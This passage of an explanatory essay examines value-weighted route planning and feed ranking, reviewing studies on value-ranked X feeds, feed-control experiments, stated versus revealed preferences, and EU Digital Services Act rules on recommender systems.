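A minimum for v, set by a public authority, isn't enough by itself. Suppose the minimum is 3 minutes per point. In the table, the residential streets save the driver 3 points and add 5 for others, so the planner still chooses them for anyone whose w is above 5. The users most concerned about their own safety would then impose the most danger on others. A second rule, that v may never be lower than w, prevents this by making the planner count a stranger's injury at least as heavily as the driver's own.

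The second rule is also not enough on its own. Suppose the residential streets took only 16 minutes, and a hurried driver set both w and v to 0.5. The main road would cost 23 and the residential streets 20, so the planner would send the driver past the children to save four minutes. If v could not go below 3, the costs would be 25.5 and 35, and the planner would choose the main road. Users could still raise v as far as they liked.

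Traffic law shouldn't be a weight, for the reason given in the earlier example of the prohibited turn. If the public wants some tolerance, such as 10% over the speed limit on a motorway, it can grant the same tolerance to everyone and confine it to roads where it makes sense. Congestion needs tolls or closures that apply to all drivers, because a voluntary weight mostly benefits drivers who leave it at zero.

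Setting the minimum for v would be difficult. A planner would need an estimate of the risk that one more car adds on each street for people outside the car, and many roads have too little crash data for a reliable estimate of even their overall risk. Until better data exist, a ban on through traffic or a low speed limit is a crude substitute, but it protects people on the street without requiring an estimate of v.

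## Can feeds and search results be ranked by a person's values?

A program can rate each post for values such as caring or achievement, multiply each rating by the user's weight for that value, and sort the feed by the total. In experiments, people could often tell a feed ranked this way from X's usual feed, but the experiments did not test whether the new feed was better for them. Most platforms' controls cover topics and sources rather than values, and their effects can fade when the user stops using them.

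### How a value-ranked feed works

The calculation is the same weighted sum as for roads:

score of a post = Σ weight × rating, summed over all values.

Suppose a program rates four posts from 0 to 6 on caring, achievement and novelty. Ana gives these values weights of 1, 0.25 and −0.5, and Ben gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Novelty | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
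|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour cooks for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| A nurse wins a prize for an invention | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 | 6 |
| A colleague announces a promotion | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | **6.5** |
| A volcano erupts | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Ana sees the neighbour first and the volcano last, while Ben sees the promotion first and the neighbour last. Negative weights would break Dijkstra's algorithm but not sorting, so Ana can push novelty down instead of just ignoring it. As with routes, only the ratios between the weights matter, so someone who moves a single slider gets the same feed at 0.25 as at 1.

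A clock can measure a route's travel time, but a person or a program has to judge how much caring a post expresses. Like the sliders discussed earlier, the ratings also have no natural unit, so there is no basis for treating six points of caring as equal to six points of achievement.

Feeds also have no destination. Every route a planner lists ends at the right address, and the driver can check afterwards whether the trip took 26 minutes. Someone who has read twenty posts has no similar way to check whether the ranking worked.

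Ranking posts one by one also ignores how they fit together. Ana may enjoy a post about a kind neighbour but not twenty in a row. Weights on individual posts can't express a wish for variety, just as weights on individual roads can't express a wish to arrive by six.

### Two experiments with 19 values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed for X that is ranked by a person's values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that have similar motives next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. For example, caring for others is roughly opposite personal success.

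The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers compared its ratings with those of at least four people per post, on 4,562 posts. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points. The model did slightly worse than people on novelty, pleasure and achievement. Part of its small overall advantage may exist because its ratings were compared with an average that included one more person, which made that average more stable.

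An error of about one point can still change a feed. If the neighbour's post had 5 points for caring instead of 6, and the nurse's had 5 instead of 4, Ana's top two posts would swap places. Ana may also see different values in a post than the average rater does.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The program then took about 270 posts from each person's feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top twenty posts from this ranking next to the top twenty in X's order, with neither feed labeled, and chose which feed contained more of the value. They did this four times, with a different value each time.

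They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. They chose correctly in 89.7% of trials for caring but only 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people, which is no better than guessing.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders from −1 to 1. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who moved more did so in 61.5%. Correcting for guessing again gives about 45% and 23%. Recognition did not fall significantly further beyond the second slider.

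The drop makes sense because several weights at once can favor different posts. Lowering a value's weight may also be hard to notice. If only a few posts express that value, the rest stay in X's order and the top of the feed hardly changes.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also looked at the 47 people who could move every slider. Their weights tended to match their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. The order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The researchers conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But a random order would also have a correlation near zero with X's, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that the new order serves people better.

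### Why recognising a feed is not enough

Participants had to identify which feed contained more of a given value, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they got all four trials right. Their answers don't show which feed they would rather read, just as a driver who can tell which route is scenic may still prefer the motorway.

Recognition tests can favour worse feeds. A feed is easiest to recognise when every post expresses the same value, but that may become tedious. Moving a few good posts up might suit someone better, even if they could hardly tell the new feed from the original. The experiments do show that the ratings and weights have a visible effect, which any useful version would need. To find out whether people benefit, researchers would have to let them use the feed for months and then ask whether they want to keep it.

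### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may still miss what someone cares about in a feed, such as humour or accuracy. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines six lists of values, three from psychology and three about online media. It starts with 145 values and removes those that a program can't identify in a single post, such as "diversity of content". It then merges values that often occur in the same posts, which leaves 78.

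A browser extension rates each post from 0 to 2 on the values a user has selected and re-ranks the user's X feed within about ten seconds. On a sample of 12 values, its model's average error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single person.

Ten of the 12 people in an interview study preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger study with 257 people, those with the full library set weights on about 38 values each, almost half of the total. Many raised "wisdom" and "usefulness" and lowered "spam, reposts, bots". Kolluri and colleagues argue that a large library lets people be more precise. For example, the average weight on "equality" was 0.50 among people with a shorter list that included it, but 0.07 among those with the full library. People with the full library may have used "tolerance" or "broadminded" instead, and some may have overlooked "equality" among so many options.

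A large library has two disadvantages. In the experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people already found it harder to recognise their feed after moving two sliders, and 38 weights are much harder to keep in mind. Similar values can also count twice, because the merging removed only values with a correlation of at least 0.6. If someone raises both "helpful" and "care, compassion, empathy", a post about a kind neighbour may score on both and beat a post that expresses one other value just as strongly.

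### What happens when researchers re-rank real feeds

Longer experiments have measured effects on people, but with values that the researchers chose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new feed algorithms in a study of 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The study ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the others each got one of the new algorithms. For example, one algorithm ranked compassionate and reasoned posts higher and insults and outrage lower, and another added news from reliable sources.

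Across all five algorithms, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

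The new algorithms also made people's reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Ranking posts by something other than engagement therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

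An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarising posts down, reduced the gap by 2.1 points. The two results make it fairly credible that ranking affects how people feel about their opponents, though the effects are small. Neither result shows what would happen if people chose the values used to rank their feeds. Someone who wants an enjoyable feed might reject the algorithm that adds news, because it made users' experience worse.

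*Compass* (2026) tested controls that let users state their preferences while scrolling. About 49% of the content they saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% for people with a simpler version. But the controls had no significant effect on content that people wanted to avoid. Users rated their time as better spent, but this difference was not significant either.

### Controls people can use now

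Of the larger social networks, Bluesky gives users the most choice. Anyone can publish a custom feed with its own ranking for others to subscribe to, and tools such as Graze let people build these feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026) points out that most users still choose from a set of existing algorithms instead of adjusting one in detail. DiResta and Kramer's MySky, mentioned earlier, allows such adjustments.

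Other platforms mainly offer control over topics:

- Instagram has a page where users can see the topics it has inferred for their Reels (short videos) and add or remove some.
- On Threads, users can publish a post that begins with "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see more or less of. The request affects their feed for three days.
- YouTube began testing a custom feed in late 2025, for which users describe what they want in their own words.
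- X lets users mute words and switch to a chronological feed. In 2025, Elon Musk also announced that users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, the company's chatbot.

A topic is different from a value, so Ana could ask for posts about her neighbourhood and get angry arguments about parking. She could express her values in ordinary words, such as "more kindness, less boasting", but that request is as ambiguous as "nothing scary" was for the route planner. If the platform doesn't show how it interpreted her request, she can judge the interpretation only by the posts that appear.

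Kagi, a paid search engine, lets users raise, lower, block or pin websites in their results. Google's "preferred sources", launched in 2025, lets users pick news sites to see more often among the top stories, but not lower the ones they distrust. These choices work like the separate numbers for individual roads in Google's route model. They can improve the results, but they don't reveal why someone likes a site, so they don't help rank sites the person has never visited.

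A search also has something closer to a destination, because the user usually wants an answer. Someone looking up the maximum dose of a painkiller gains nothing from a wrong answer on a site they like. A search engine could therefore rank results by relevance and accuracy first, and use personal weights only to order results that are about equally good.

### Do the controls work?

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation published a study in which more than 20,000 volunteers tested YouTube's controls. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button. When they clicked it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, and which one depended on the volunteer's group. Mozilla estimated that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, and that "Not interested" prevented 11%.

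*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from simulated users, also using data from 2022. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method. No method significantly reduced unwanted recommendations in the list next to a playing video.

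The simulated users targeted one topic and stopped watching videos about it, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button on all kinds of videos and might have kept watching similar ones. So the button may work well for someone who uses it consistently, but much less well in ordinary use. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% didn't know the button existed.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with accounts that had identical viewing histories. In their first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them as "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts without any history. But the "Not Interested" button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or long-press the video.

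The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. For accounts that had only skipped the topic's videos before, the number of these videos rose significantly in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. For cooking and fitness, significant increases were less common among accounts that had used the button.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. That seems fair for someone trying to stop gambling, but a person who starts watching cooking videos again may just want to cook. TikTok receives the same signal from both. A lasting weight would let the first person keep betting videos out of the feed even after a weak moment, provided TikTok didn't let new viewing override it.

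A control can also fail to give users the feed they want because no better posts are available. *PILOT* (2025), a study of controls for writing one's own feed rules, notes that this can happen even if the control works correctly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had the same problem, since they could only rearrange posts that X had already selected, while X itself could draw on many more.

### What European law requires

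The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some say over ranking, but no right to set weights. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, in the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

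Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. A chronological feed of the accounts someone follows is a common way to comply.

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and have that choice last. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had sued because the apps kept returning users to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

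The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In June 2025, it accepted binding commitments from the online shop AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. Its first fine under the Act, 120 million euros for X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026, it extended its investigation of X to the recommender system. The following month, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations.

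Even if users can keep a profiled feed turned off, its effects may persist. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X in which some users changed feeds. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching, so a chronological feed would still show them.

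### Clicks or considered statements?

Platforms mostly infer what people want from their behavior. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest actually hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

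In one model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Once further posts are worth nothing to the thoughtful side, the impulsive side keeps the user reading for another p / (1 − p) posts on average.

In this invented example, a worthwhile post has a value of 1.5 and reading any post costs 1, because the user could be doing something else:

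| App | p | Worthwhile posts | Posts read | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third apps both increase the session from 11 posts to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even if the people running it want to help users. In the last case, a user who foresees the result won't open the app at all. This could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

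Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the real ones. One objection is that people's statements can be less honest than their clicks. Someone may claim to want lectures because that sounds respectable, but enjoy comedies much more. Statements can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) studied 698 users of a news recommender. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, compared with about 62% when the researchers shuffled the interests between users. But the stated interests missed much of the rest of what they read.

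*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measures the disagreement by comparing how young adults divide a limited number of coins among kinds of posts with what they engage with in a mock feed. Limiting the coins is a good idea because it forces people to make trade-offs, when they could otherwise say yes to every worthy topic. However, people may engage with low-quality news because they want to criticise it, not because they want more of it.

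Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 users rated about ten tweets that the engagement ranking had selected for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards political opponents. Users wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but they slightly preferred its tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations.

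So clicks were a poor guide mainly for politics, where people may react to posts they would rather not see. A platform could use clicks to learn which cooking videos someone likes, and ask them how much political anger they want to see. It could also use clicks to predict a person's considered answers, so they wouldn't have to rate every post.

### Could people's own values narrow what they see?

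Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who choose their own values could therefore get a calmer feed with fewer opposing views.

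This evidence is limited because the ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, about half of which had been selected for engagement. Users might welcome polite posts from political opponents if the pool contained any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was much less hostile and favoured the user's own side no more than the other rankings did. They also cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. The narrowing may therefore be specific to politics.

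Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can reduce a value's weight, for example by keeping it within the normal range among all users. Such a limit needs a stronger justification than the limits on route planners. A driver who ignores risks to others endangers people on the street, while someone who reads only posts they agree with mainly affects their own view of the world. Their feed may also affect politics more widely, but the field experiments suggest that changing one person's feed has a small political effect.

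A milder solution is to show people what their weights remove. Ana's feed could show her that lowering the weight on novelty also hid most posts from other countries, and let her bring some of them back. This would leave the choice to her, and it would help people who narrow their feeds by accident, though not those who do it deliberately.
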